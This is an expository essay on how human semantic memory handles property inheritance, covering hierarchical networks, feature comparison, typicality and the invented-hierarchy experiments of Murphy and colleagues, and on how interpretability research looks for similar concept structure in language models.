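# Property Inheritance in Human Memory and Feature Hierarchies in Neural Networks

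## Concepts, features and inherited properties

Most people know that a canary breathes, though few have ever heard anyone say so. How they know this is one of the older questions about semantic memory, the general knowledge of word meanings, categories and facts that people can use without recalling where they learned it. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a review, gives the example of knowing that Paris is the capital of France without remembering learning it. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished semantic memory from memory of personal events in 1972. *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024) reports that he traced the term to Quillian's 1966 doctoral dissertation. Quillian's work also supplied the oldest of the three main answers to the canary question.

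Collins and Quillian's network, designed in the late 1960s, models memory as a taxonomy, meaning a set of categories ordered by inclusion, such as canary, bird and animal. An is-a link joins each category to the more general one that contains it. The network stores "breathes" once, at "animal", and a search from "canary" finds it two links up.

A rival account explains property inheritance by feature overlap instead of links between concepts. On this view, a person stores one set of properties for canaries and another for animals, and works out how well they match at the time of the judgment. The person infers that a canary breathes from the many other properties it shares with things that breathe.

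The remaining account also drops the lists. In this account, knowledge is stored in the strengths of many connections between simple units, and experience adjusts these strengths gradually. Each concept is a pattern of activity over the same set of units. The pattern for canaries is similar to the patterns for other animals, so connections that produce a property for other animals, such as breathing, also produce it for canaries.

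Kumar (2020), in *Semantic memory*, sorts computational models into networks built from people's word associations, feature models built from properties that people list, and distributional models built from ordinary text. Like the distributional models, a language model learns from text, and it stores what it learns in connection strengths. It could still behave as if it stored concepts in a tree, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

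### Inheritance, defaults and induction

In property inheritance, a specific category takes on the properties of a more general one. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) gives the example of someone who learns that dogs have the T9 hormone and concludes that corgis have it too. Experimenters prefer unfamiliar properties like this one, or nonsense ones such as "is daxable", because nobody can answer from prior knowledge, so any answer has to be based on the relation between the two categories.

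If "dogs have the hormone" means every dog, it follows deductively that corgis have it, but everyday knowledge of categories allows exceptions. Birds fly and penguins don't, so "flies" is at best a default for birds, meaning a property assumed of every member unless an exception is known. A hierarchy can store "flies" at "bird" and a note at "penguin" that cancels it. Storing "flies" only with the species that fly would make the note unnecessary, but would also remove any reason to expect a newly discovered finch to fly.

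Category-based induction is broader than property inheritance. It covers any extension of a property from one category to another because the two are related, including between categories at the same level. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example that people who hear that robins have sesamoid bones extend the property to sparrows far more readily than to whales. This inference is a matter of degree rather than deduction, since sparrows are not a kind of robin.

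Inheritance is easy to confuse with generalization between related things. Sobotka and colleagues introduce their subject as inheritance, saying that people infer an object's properties from its category, but they then measure how far a property learned for one invented creature spreads to its nearest relative. A model could do well on that test without having any representation that corresponds to "bird". The accounts also differ more sharply over inheritance. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people are readier to pass a property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins. If so, a plain taxonomy can't explain the difference by itself, because it passes a property to all members alike.

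### Language models and directions

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the example "The best pet is a", for which a good model gives "dog" and "cat" high probabilities. Training doesn't supply a separate table of animals; it runs huge amounts of text through the network and adjusts its internal numbers to make the predictions less wrong.

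Inside the network each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and this is the representation that researchers study. Most current models are transformers, which work by repeatedly adding to that vector. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

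Here $h_0$ is the vector the token starts with. The attention terms add information from other positions in the text, so the vector for "bank" can include information from a nearby "river". The MLP terms transform the vector at its own position, and much factual recall seems to happen there.

One can picture the vector as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as it has numbers. A direction in that space is another arrow $v$, and the sum of products $v \cdot h = \sum_i v_i h_i$ measures how far the representation $h$ points along it. If this number is high when the text concerns birds and low when it doesn't, $v$ is a candidate concept direction for "bird". The hope that concepts lie along directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) illustrates it with a well-known result from 2013, in which arithmetic on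 a network's word vectors roughly gives

$$v(\text{king}) - v(\text{man}) + v(\text{woman}) \approx v(\text{queen})$$

Early work looked for concepts in individual neurons, but Barez and colleagues explain that many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. A neuron is therefore a poor label for a concept, which is why researchers use directions instead. Psychologists met a similar problem in word vectors. In a glossary that 52 scholars of semantic memory put together by vote, Reilly and colleagues note that many such vectors have 300 dimensions and that no single dimension is comparable to a psychological one such as colour or disgust. Two of the scholars, Gary Lupyan and Evelina Fedorenko, disagreed with the emphasis on interpretable dimensions. They thought opaque dimensions might describe human meaning better, and that it might be possible to project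 them onto interpretable ones such as concreteness. Measuring a representation along a chosen direction is a projection of this kind.

A direction that lines up with a concept must pass further tests before it can be labelled with that concept. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate these tests with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers isolated in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The direction was sensitive, becoming active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It was also specific, since only the bridge drove it to its highest values, which is evidence against its being a direction for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge. This last test matters most here because a direction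 can reliably track a concept such as birds even if the rest of the network does not use it.

A direction can pass all of these tests without being the only place where a model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines a request. Researchers found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but other, undiscovered structures may well have the same effect. There may well also be undiscovered structures that represent "bird".

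The main reason to look inside a system is that its answers alone rarely distinguish between the three accounts, which all predict a "yes" to the question of whether canaries breathe. Researchers can routinely record every unit in a network whose weights are available, change one thing and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Psychologists and interpretability researchers mean different things by "feature". In their glossary, Reilly and colleagues define a semantic feature as a component of a concept, such as [has wings] for BIRD. A concept is then roughly a collection of such features, usually marked present or absent.

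In interpretability, a feature is a part of a model, but researchers use the word for different parts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions, components of circuits and, as the dominant current use, entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's representations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and each entry in that dictionary is also called a latent.

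The confusion is worse than a shared word usually causes, because the two senses sit at different levels. A "bird feature" in a language model stands for what a psychologist would call a concept or a category. The Golden Gate Bridge feature stands for one particular object and isn't a property of anything. So when someone writes that two concepts share features, it may mean that canaries and robins both have wings, or that the same latents become active on both words, and the second can be true without the first. "Property" is the safer word for what is true of a bird, with "direction" or "latent" for the thing in the network. (The name "feature overlap" is too well established to change; it refers to shared properties.)

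### Storage, computation and geometry

The question "Does the network have a taxonomy?" combines at least three questions: what the network stores, how it computes an answer, and how its representations are arranged, for example which ones lie close together. *Walking across Wikipedia*, a paper on memory search, draws a related distinction between how knowledge is represented, organised and searched.

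How a system stores a property and how it looks that property up can vary independently. A program might store "breathes" once, at "animal", and climb the is-a links to answer questions about canaries. If it then copied the property down to every species to save time, it would answer by looking under "canary" without climbing, even though the links and the entry at "animal" would still be there. The hierarchy would be visible in the program's storage but not in its response times. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a debate between stored taxonomic knowledge and computed similarity. Both sides could be right, because one makes a claim about storage and the other about computation.

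Geometry is the easiest of the three to measure in a network and also the easiest to overinterpret. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The result depends on the space as well as the concepts. Reilly and colleagues observe that knives and guns are close together as weapons and far apart as kitchen implements. A clustering program can turn a set of cosines into a tree by joining the two closest items, treating the pair as one item, and repeating until all the items are joined.

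Suppose, then, that a system stores nothing but four separate lists:

| Animal | Stored properties |
|---|---|
| canary | skin, moves, wings, feathers, yellow |
| robin | skin, moves, wings, feathers, red breast |
| salmon | skin, moves, gills, scales, pink flesh |
| carp | skin, moves, gills, scales, whiskers |

Each list can be written as a vector with a 1 for every property present and a 0 for every one absent. Each animal has five properties, so the cosine between two animals is the number they share divided by five. The cosine is 0.8 for canary and robin, 0.8 for salmon and carp, and 0.4 for every bird-fish pair. A clustering program therefore returns a tree with the two birds on one branch and the two fish on the other. Yet the system has no entry for "bird" and no is-a link, and it stores "skin" four times. To check whether a canary has skin, it reads only the canary's row. If it extended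 new properties in proportion to cosine, it would also generalise in a way that looks taxonomic, since a property learned about canaries would pass to robins twice as strongly as to salmon.

A tree can also mislead simply because the clustering program always returns one, even for random numbers. To guard against this, Sobotka and colleagues trained language models on text that described invented creatures without stating their category tree. Clustering the models' representations recovered the tree after this training but not before, so the tree reflects something the models learned. This control can't distinguish a stored hierarchy from the four lists, and it wasn't meant to. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that hierarchical structure appears among the representations of a very simple deep network through learning alone, which is another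 reason for care.

Evidence about computation has to come from elsewhere. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes methods that find directions from work on circuits, in which researchers examine how several components interact to carry out a computation. An experimenter might alter whatever the network holds for "animal", leave "canary" alone, and see whether the network changes its answer about whether a canary breathes. This test would not be possible in the system with four lists, which holds nothing for "animal" that could be altered.

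### Comparing people with networks

Data on human semantic memory are mostly response times and ratings, while data on networks are probabilities, vectors and the results of interventions. Using a finding about human memory to predict a result in networks requires an assumption about how the two kinds of measurement correspond, and that assumption can be wrong even when the theory is right.

Ratings are the easier case. Rodriguez and colleagues put questions of the form "given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" to language models and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

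$$P_{\text{rel}}(\text{Yes}) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2 scores 0.75. This score can reasonably stand in for a person's rating of how convincing the inference is, but not for how long the person took to answer.

Human response times are harder to compare with a transformer's processing, because a standard transformer runs through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for a counterpart to response time within the layers. They converted the representation at each layer into a provisional prediction and recorded the "time to decision", the point from which the correct answer stayed ahead of the incorrect one through the final layer. One of their tasks used 19 animals that 108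 people had sorted into categories by moving a computer mouse, so the data could show hesitant paths as well as slow responses. Thirteen of the animals were typical of their category, such as the salmon (a fish), and six were atypical, such as the whale (a mammal that is easily mistaken for a fish).

In tasks that compared such items, the models generally settled on an answer in later layers when there was a tempting wrong answer, and the difference shrank as models got larger. Measures taken across the layers also predicted the human data better than the final output alone. These results give some support for comparing processing across layers with human processing. They are weaker evidence about typicality, because a whale is an atypical mammal that also resembles a fish, and either fact could delay the decision.

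The same choice arises for the distance effect, the finding that people answer more slowly when more is-a links separate the two terms of a sentence. For a language model, this could mean that the right answer becomes the most probable at a later layer for "a canary is an animal" than for "a canary is a bird". It could also mean that "Yes" is less probable for the first sentence, or that the cosine between its two terms is smaller. A model might show only one of these differences, so the experimenter has to choose which one counts as the distance effect before looking at the results.

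## Do people reach "animal" through "bird"? The sentence-timing experiments

The distance effect began as a prediction about people, based on a theory from computer science. In the 1960s Ross Quillian was trying to write a program that could understand language. According to *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a chapter of a Baylor University student laboratory manual, he needed to store many facts in little space and find any of them quickly. The psychologist Allan Collins saw how well parts of the program worked and suspected that human memory might be organised the same way. *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net*, a report from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, proposed a single memory format both as a practical way to store facts in a computer and as a theory of human long-term memory.

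### The 1969 network

In the network Collins and Quillian published in 1969, each node stands for a concept. Besides is-a links, the network has property links, with labels such as "has", "can" and "is", which run from a concept to the things that are true of it.

Under the principle of cognitive economy, each property is stored at the most general node to which it applies. If a person knows 200 kinds of animal and ten properties that all of them share, listing the properties separately for each kind would take 2,000 entries. Cognitive economy requires only ten entries, stored at "animal", because each kind inherits them through is-a links. Langston, in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*, points out that the principle came from a computer model, and computers had little memory to spare. Nobody has shown that brains are short of space in the same way.

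Exceptions are stored lower in the hierarchy, at the concept they apply to. The fact that ostriches can't fly, stored at "ostrich", doesn't conflict with the default at "bird", because a search that starts at "ostrich" reaches the exception first.

To check "a canary has skin", a person starts at the "canary" node, which stores properties such as being yellow and singing, but not having skin. The person then follows the is-a link up to "bird", which stores wings and feathers but not skin. A second link leads to "animal", where the person finds "has skin", stops searching and answers "true". To check "a canary can sing", the person finds the match at "canary" and doesn't need to follow any links.

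If each step up takes time, it should be possible to measure the climb with a clock. People in the experiments read short sentences of this kind and pressed one button for true and another for false. Collins and Quillian timed the answers. Baylor University gives the increase as about 75 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) for each level, which amounts to

$$RT \approx a + 75\,d$$

where $RT$ is the response time in milliseconds, $d$ is the number of is-a links that the search climbs, and $a$ covers everything else, such as reading the sentence and pressing the button. On these figures, people should confirm "a canary has skin" about 150 milliseconds later than "a canary can sing".

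The slope was about the same for sentences about categories and sentences about properties, though $a$ can differ between the two. This match is the most impressive part of the result, because a single process of climbing explains both slopes. "A canary is an animal" tests only the is-a links, while "A canary has skin" also tests cognitive economy, since people need to climb to verify it only if "skin" is stored at "animal" and nowhere nearer. If people had copied "skin" down to "canary", times for property sentences should have stayed flat while times for category sentences rose.

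The model covered only true sentences. Collins and Quillian concluded that people can reject a false sentence in too many ways for anyone to predict how long it will take. To reject "a shark plays basketball", one person may think of sharks having no arms and another of the ocean having no courts. Holyoak and Glass (1975) nevertheless tried to classify these ways in *The Role of Contradictions and Counterexamples in the Rejection of False Sentences*. They proposed that people reject "all birds are dogs" because the two concepts contradict each other, but reject "all birds are robins" by thinking of a counterexample, such as a canary.

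Lorch (1976), in *The Processing of False Propositions*, tested both routes and found some evidence that people use a taxonomy. People rejected sentences such as "all skunks are beavers" faster when they could more easily retrieve the animals' shared immediate category, which is hard to explain if people never consult category links. But they were also slower when the two animals were more alike, which a tree of category links alone does not predict.

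### Animals before mammals

Singing is among the first things that come to mind about canaries, while hardly anyone thinks of their skin, so "a canary can sing" and "a canary has skin" differ in more than distance. Conrad raised this objection in *Cognitive Economy in Semantic Memory* (1972), arguing that the time to confirm a property depends on how often people associate it with the word. McGill University's lecture outline *long term memory* lists this effect among the main problems for the hierarchical model.

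The objection challenges the central evidence from 1969 because properties specific to a species tend to be the ones people mention when they talk about it. A person who stored both "sings" and "has skin" directly at "canary", with a stronger link to "sings", would produce the same order of response times as a person who climbs from "canary" through "bird" to "animal". Cases where the two explanations predict different times can help distinguish them. For example, the hierarchy places "can fly" at "bird", one link above "eagle", but flying is one of the first things people think of when they hear "eagle". If people confirm "an eagle can fly" as fast as any property stored at "eagle" itself, their response times show no delay from climbing to "bird".

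Sentences about categories have a similar problem. More general categories are also larger, and many early experiments compared large categories with small ones. Lorch complains that these experiments usually didn't control for how common the words were or how strongly people associated the instance with each category. Both factors affect response times and often vary with category size.

Judgments about mammals fit the hierarchy worst. Because "mammal" lies between "dog" and "animal", the hierarchy predicts that people will confirm "a dog is a mammal" faster than "a dog is an animal". Lorch reports that the advantage of the smaller category disappears or even reverses when people judge instances against "mammal" and "animal", and one of the papers he cites on this point is by Collins and Quillian themselves. In a 1973 study by Rips, Shoben and Smith, which Cedrus adapted as a demonstration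 experiment, people confirmed "a robin is a bird" faster than "a robin is an animal", as the hierarchy predicts, but the order reversed when the nearer category was "mammal".

One could defend the network by saying that the hierarchy in people's heads differs from the one in biology books. Perhaps "dog" links directly to "animal", and "mammal" is added later, at school, and isn't on the path between them. This is quite plausible, but it removes most of the theory's predictive power, because the only way to discover a person's hierarchy would be to look at the response times it was supposed to predict.

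Rips, Shoben and Smith preferred to explain the response times by how closely related the two concepts are in meaning, and their feature comparison model falls under the feature overlap account. The network model also could not easily account for typicality, because it gave every member of a category the same kind of link.

People often do take longer over more distant categories. In *Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory*, Okabayashi and Amemiya (1993) ran a true-or-false experiment modelled on the 1969 one, and most of their results fit the network model, though some did not. The critics disputed whether distance in a hierarchy is the cause.

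### Spreading activation

Collins and Elizabeth Loftus revised the theory in 1975. In their version, reading a word activates its node, and the activation spreads along links to neighbouring nodes. When someone reads "a canary is an animal", activation spreads from both "canary" and "animal". Where the two meet, the links they followed form a path between the concepts, and the person can check whether that path supports the sentence.

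Spreading activation also explains results from the lexical decision task, in which a person sees a string of letters and decides whether it is a word. Baylor University gives typical times of 600 milliseconds for "nurse" after an unrelated word and 550 after "doctor". On this account, some activation has already reached "nurse" by the time it appears. This effect, called priming, is good evidence that people store related concepts in some connected way. It provides little evidence about taxonomies, though, since a nurse is not a kind of doctor.

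Collins and Loftus revised the network so that any node could connect to any other, whatever their levels. The network was no longer a tree, because a concept could now have more than one category directly above it, which a strict taxonomy does not allow. *Conceptual Hierarchies in a Flat Attractor Network* (O'Connor, Cree and McRae, 2009) gives the example of a knife, which can be a weapon, a tool or a utensil. Collins and Loftus also weighted the links from members to categories, so that "carrot" could have a stronger connection to "vegetable" than "pumpkin" has. They called this weight criteriality. With these changes the theory could describe a large body of data, including typicality.

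However, the 1975 model ruled out few possible results. The 1969 model predicted that people would confirm that a dog is a mammal faster than they would confirm that it is an animal, but they confirmed "animal" faster. The 1975 model can explain this with a strong direct link from "dog" to "animal" and a weak one from "dog" to "mammal", but it could have explained the opposite result by swapping the strengths. O'Connor and colleagues attribute this problem to the lack of an account of where the links come from. Nothing in the theory determines which nodes are connected or how strongly, and without that, they write, such models "may be unfalsifiable".

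A theorist can avoid this problem, for example, by measuring the strength of each link separately, perhaps by asking people what comes to mind when they hear a word, and then using those strengths to predict response times. Another option is to build a model that learns its connection strengths from experience, which O'Connor and colleagues give as the reason for the turn to learned networks. Neither approach would support the original claim, because if "canary" can have its own link to "animal", whether people go through "bird" depends on the person and the pair of words.

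### Teaching people a new hierarchy

Asking people about canaries can't settle the matter completely, because nobody knows what each person has already learned. In *Semantic Memory Redux* (2012), Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic taught people new hierarchies instead, because they thought that familiar categories hid too many differences between people. One student may have memorised that whales are mammals, and so have no need to work it out. Another may have a private category of four-legged mammals, which adds a level that the experimenter doesn't know about. A 1972 experiment had taught people new properties, but about familiar categories such as hawk, bird and animal, so it had the same problem.

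In all four of their experiments, Murphy and colleagues used hierarchies with four levels and sentences of the form "all S are P". To test the effect of distance, they kept S at the lowest level and moved P up, so that one, two or three links separated the terms. To test the effect of level, they kept the terms one link apart and moved both up together. Collins and Quillian's model predicts that response times will rise with distance, and gives no strong reason for them to change with level.

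In Experiment 1, twenty-four students at New York University studied shapes that differed in size, pattern, colour and position on the screen. The properties were nested, though no one mentioned a hierarchy to the students. In one version, all dotted shapes were green, all green shapes were large and all large shapes were on the left, but not the other way round. Each student saw 30 presentations, with a verbal description before each picture, and then judged sentences such as "all dotted things are green" (one link) and "all dotted things are left" (three links).

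In a different part of the same set, all tiny shapes were black and all black shapes were tiny. Neither property was above the other, because neither covered more cases. A category is more general only if it contains at least two kinds of thing, so a hierarchy grows quickly with each level. Murphy and colleagues therefore cut some branches short to keep the task learnable.

The distance effect did not appear. True sentences took an average of 2196, 2386 and 2382 milliseconds for one, two and three links, and these differences were not statistically significant. Level did affect the times. When the terms were one link apart, the average rose from 2157 milliseconds at the lowest level to 2525 at the second and 2746 at the third. This comparison leaves out four students who had no usable times in some conditions. Accuracy also fell, from roughly 72 per cent at the two lower levels to 57 per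 cent at the third.

Murphy and colleagues explain both results by the students' memory for individual shapes. To judge "all dotted things are green", a student recalls the dotted shapes and checks their colour. Checking whether they are on the left is just as easy, because the student remembers each shape's position along with its colour. But there were four times as many large shapes as dotted ones, so "all large things are left" requires more checking. On this explanation, the students answered questions about a hierarchy without having one in memory.

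This experiment alone is a weak test of the 1969 model. The original effect was about 75 milliseconds per link, which an experiment with 24 people and answers that took over two seconds could easily miss. The average answer time did rise by 190 milliseconds between one link and two. The later experiments are more persuasive because their results were in the opposite direction.

Experiment 2 used categories much closer to ordinary ones. Students learned the names of invented bugs at four levels. A ZIM was rounded, brown, spotted and two-legged. Every ZIM was also a HOBNIK, every HOBNIK a FACNER, and every FACNER a SUP. Each higher category required fewer features, and a SUP only had to be rounded. The students studied a sheet of pictures for each name and repeated a test at each level until they made no mistakes. They learned the levels from bottom to top in half the design and from top to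 bottom in the other half. They were not shown a diagram of the hierarchy or told that all ZIMs are SUPs, although the nesting was easy to notice. Of 33 students, 23 learned the material well enough for Murphy and colleagues to analyse their answers.

These students were fastest when the terms were farthest apart. Those who had learned from the bottom up took 3.5 seconds when the terms were one link apart, 3.3 seconds for two links and 2.9 for three. They were also more accurate over the longer distances.

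Feature comparison offers a natural explanation, because a more general category has fewer properties to compare. A student can decide whether ZIMs are SUPs by checking only whether ZIMs are rounded, but has to check the shape, the pattern and the legs to decide whether they are HOBNIKs. The students hadn't simply learned the most general names better, because those names had no overall advantage when students matched names to pictures. The result also broadly fits what Murphy and colleagues expected from Rumelhart's network, which learns the properties of things without any is-a links, though they did not test the network on their bugs.

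These students had learned properties and names, and a critic could argue that a real taxonomy needs explicit teaching. Experiment 3 removed the properties and taught the hierarchy directly, which should give it the best chance of being stored in memory. Twenty students memorised a tree diagram of nearly the same nonsense names, with no pictures or information about what the names meant, and had to redraw the whole tree correctly before going on.

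Yet the distance effect was again reversed, with students answering more than a second faster at the longest distance than at the others. Properties can't explain this reversal, because the experiment didn't include any. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the students used the layout of the page. The diagram had one top category on the left and the other on the right, so a student could answer a question about a top category by remembering whether both names were on the same side. They offer this as a guess, and accept that the similar results of Experiments 2 and 3 may be a coincidence.

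In both experiments, the top level had only two names, so it may have been easy for reasons unrelated to distance. When the top level is left out and one link is compared with two, Experiment 2 still shows no sizeable slowdown. Experiment 3 gave mixed results, which don't support the hierarchy either. Students who had learned from the bottom up took 0.9 seconds longer over two links than over one, while students who had learned from the top down took 1.1 seconds less.

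### Learning the links by rote

Something might have been wrong with the names, the tree or the test, so Experiment 4 kept all three and changed only how people learned. Twenty-two students memorised 16 sentences, each joining two neighbouring levels, such as "all PIMs are BOTs". They saw no bugs and no diagram. To move on, they had to complete at least 80 per cent of sentences correctly from memory. The final test included the sentences they had learned and others they could answer only by combining two or three of those.

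Now the distance effect appeared, and it was large. True sentences took 3.3 seconds for one link, 5.3 for two and 6.9 for three. The increase from one link to two is weak evidence, because the students had memorised the one-link sentences and any theory would predict faster answers to them. The increase from two to three is a better test, because the students had to infer the answer in both cases. That increase was about 1.6 seconds and statistically significant. Accuracy fell from 87 per cent for the learned sentences to 67 and 69 per cent for the inferred ones.

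| What people learned | One link | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (Experiment 1) | 2.2 s | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Invented bugs, bottom level first (Experiment 2) | 3.5 s | 3.3 s | 2.9 s |
| Invented bugs, top level first (Experiment 2) | 4.2 s | 4.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Tree diagram, bottom level first (Experiment 3) | 4.9 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |
| Tree diagram, top level first (Experiment 3) | 5.7 s | 4.6 s | 3.7 s |
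| Pairs of names by rote (Experiment 4) | 3.3 s | 5.3 s | 6.9 s |

So people can do what Collins and Quillian described. When they know only is-a links, they follow the links one at a time, and each link takes time. But the effect disappeared when people had even a little more information, either a picture of the tree or a few properties for each bug.

The size of the effect also makes it hard to connect to the original one. An extra link took more than twenty times as long in Experiment 4 as in 1969. Some of the difference must be due to the unfamiliar names, and practice would surely make students faster. But a student combining "all PIMs are BOTs" with "all BOTs are RELs" is reasoning deliberately from memorised sentences, and it is far from obvious that people do a faster version of the same thing when they agree that canaries have skin.

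### Cheap memory and slow inference

Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can infer properties by moving up a hierarchy, but avoid doing so when they have a better option, because it is slow and prone to error. Cognitive economy saves storage, but if memory is plentiful and time is scarce, a person does better to store "dogs breathe" as a separate fact and have it ready when they see a dog.

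This explains why the early experiments with familiar categories gave mixed results. Someone who works with killer whales has probably stored the fact that they breathe air, but may never have stored it about robins. That person might remember one answer and infer the other, so one person can use both methods, and the mixture will differ between people. Studies of how people recognise objects also suggest that a person who sees a sparrow can classify it as an animal without first identifying it as a sparrow.

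Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that results from artificial hierarchies may not apply to real semantic memory. The hierarchies were small, the students had only just learned them, and a ZIM with four properties is a much simpler concept than a dog. People build up real semantic memory over years of repeated experience, and its organisation may change over that time. To find out, Murphy and colleagues suggest teaching people a larger network over several days. They guess that the reversed effects would flatten out with practice, because people would get faster at retrieving every answer directly. They don't expect a distance effect to emerge, though none of the four experiments tests these predictions.

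Even so, some knowledge is very hard to explain without inheritance. Most people have seen hundreds of squirrels and never noticed whether one was breathing, so their certainty that squirrels breathe can't come from memories of particular squirrels. Murphy and colleagues think people probably work it out from the fact that squirrels are mammals and mammals breathe air. A defender of feature overlap could answer that squirrels share many other properties with things that breathe.

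That answer doesn't work for a completely new category. Suppose a friend says she has a muffelet, a new kind of dog. You would immediately assume that it has four legs, breathes and probably barks. You have no stored properties for "muffelet" to compare with those of dogs, so you must infer all of this from the is-a link between "muffelet" and "dog".

The muffelet example strongly supports property inheritance but gives much weaker support to the 1969 network as a whole. It requires only one step, from "muffelet" to "dog". You would conclude that a muffelet breathes whether "breathes" is stored at "dog" or two links further up at "animal".

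## Typical and untypical members: robins, penguins and shared features

Someone who hears about a muffelet probably pictures an ordinary dog, not an extreme one such as a chihuahua. People treat some members of a category as better examples than others, and a network with identical is-a links can't represent this difference. Eleanor Rosch measured it in 1975. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) describes how 209 native English speakers in her study rated 565 items in ten categories, from 1 (most typical) to 7 (least typical). They rated robins and canaries as more typical birds than penguins and emus, and chairs and sofas as more typical furniture than clocks and vases.

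The ratings also predict behaviour in tasks that don't mention typicality. In their 1973 sentence experiments, Rips, Shoben and Smith found that people confirmed category membership faster for typical members than for untypical ones. They suspected that similarity was the cause, so they asked people to rate how alike pairs of animals were. A scaling program turned these similarity ratings into maps, with similar animals close together. The maps of birds and mammals each had two dimensions, which appeared to be size and ferocity. The maps also included the category words, and an animal's distance from its category word helped to predict how long people took to confirm that it belonged to the category.

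Caramazza, Hersh and Torgerson (1976), in *Subjective Structures and Operations in Semantic Memory*, objected that distances on the maps correlated with the original ratings at only 0.68 for birds and 0.65 for mammals. They attributed the poor fit to mixing the similarity of two members, such as lion and mouse, with the typicality of a member, such as rabbit, within the category "mammal". They left the category words out of their own map. Fifteen students rated all 435 pairs of 30 mammals, birds and fish, and distances on the resulting map correlated with the ratings at 0.93 within categories. Sixteen other students then saw two animals at a time and judged whether they belonged to the same category. For pairs that did, distance predicted the response times, and adding typicality ratings didn't improve the prediction. Similarity may therefore explain much of what looks like typicality, although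 these students compared two animals rather than an animal and a category name.

Categories also have uncertain boundaries. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people in two separate sessions whether various items belonged to everyday categories. People agreed about the clear cases but disagreed about items in between, and some changed their answers in the second session. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) digitised data from this study on 449 items in 18 categories, in which a dress is typical clothing and a bandaid much less so.

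### Family resemblance

Rosch and Carolyn Mervis proposed in 1975 that typicality comes from family resemblance. They took the term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things people call games have no single property in common. Instead, they have overlapping similarities, just as relatives may share a nose or a walk without the whole family having any one trait. Rosch and Mervis had people list the properties of members of everyday categories, then gave each member a score that rose with the number of other members sharing its properties. People generally rated the members with high scores as typical.

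Six birds and eight properties are enough to see how such a score works. Each property is worth as many points as there are birds in the table that have it, and a bird's score is the total for the properties it has:

$$F_i = \sum_j x_{ij}\,n_j$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if bird $i$ has property $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $n_j$ is the number of birds with property $j$.

| Bird | Feathers | Lays eggs | Flies | Perches | Sings | Swims | Eats fish | Webbed feet | Score |
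|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| sparrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| canary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| kingfisher | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| duck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| penguin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| *Points* | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

Every bird here has five properties, but the robin scores higher than the penguin because more of the other birds share its properties. Feathers and eggs give every bird the same 12 points, so the ranking depends only on properties that some birds lack.

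The score also depends on which birds are in the table. If two more species of penguin replace the sparrow and the canary, the penguin scores 24 and the robin 18. On this account, typicality reflects the sample of birds a person has met or heard about, so someone who grew up in Antarctica might rank the robin and the penguin differently. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* gives a related definition for a simple network, in which an item's typicality is its position along the axis the network has learned for a category distinction. This position depends on the statistics of the training data.

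### The feature comparison model

In 1974 Smith, Shoben and Rips turned these ideas into a model of how people judge sentences. The model treats each concept as a list of properties. Some are defining properties, which a thing must have to belong to the category, and others are characteristic properties, which members usually have. For birds, having feathers could be a defining property and flying a characteristic one.

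A person judging "a robin is a bird" first compares the two lists as a whole, without separating defining properties from characteristic ones. This check is fast and gives only a measure of overlap. If the overlap is above an upper threshold, the person answers "true" immediately. If it is below a lower threshold, the person immediately answers "false". Anywhere in between, the person makes a second, slower check of the defining properties alone. The average response time is then

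$$RT = a + p\,b$$

where $a$ covers reading, the first check and the button press, $b$ is the extra time for the second check, and $p$ is the probability that the first check is inconclusive.

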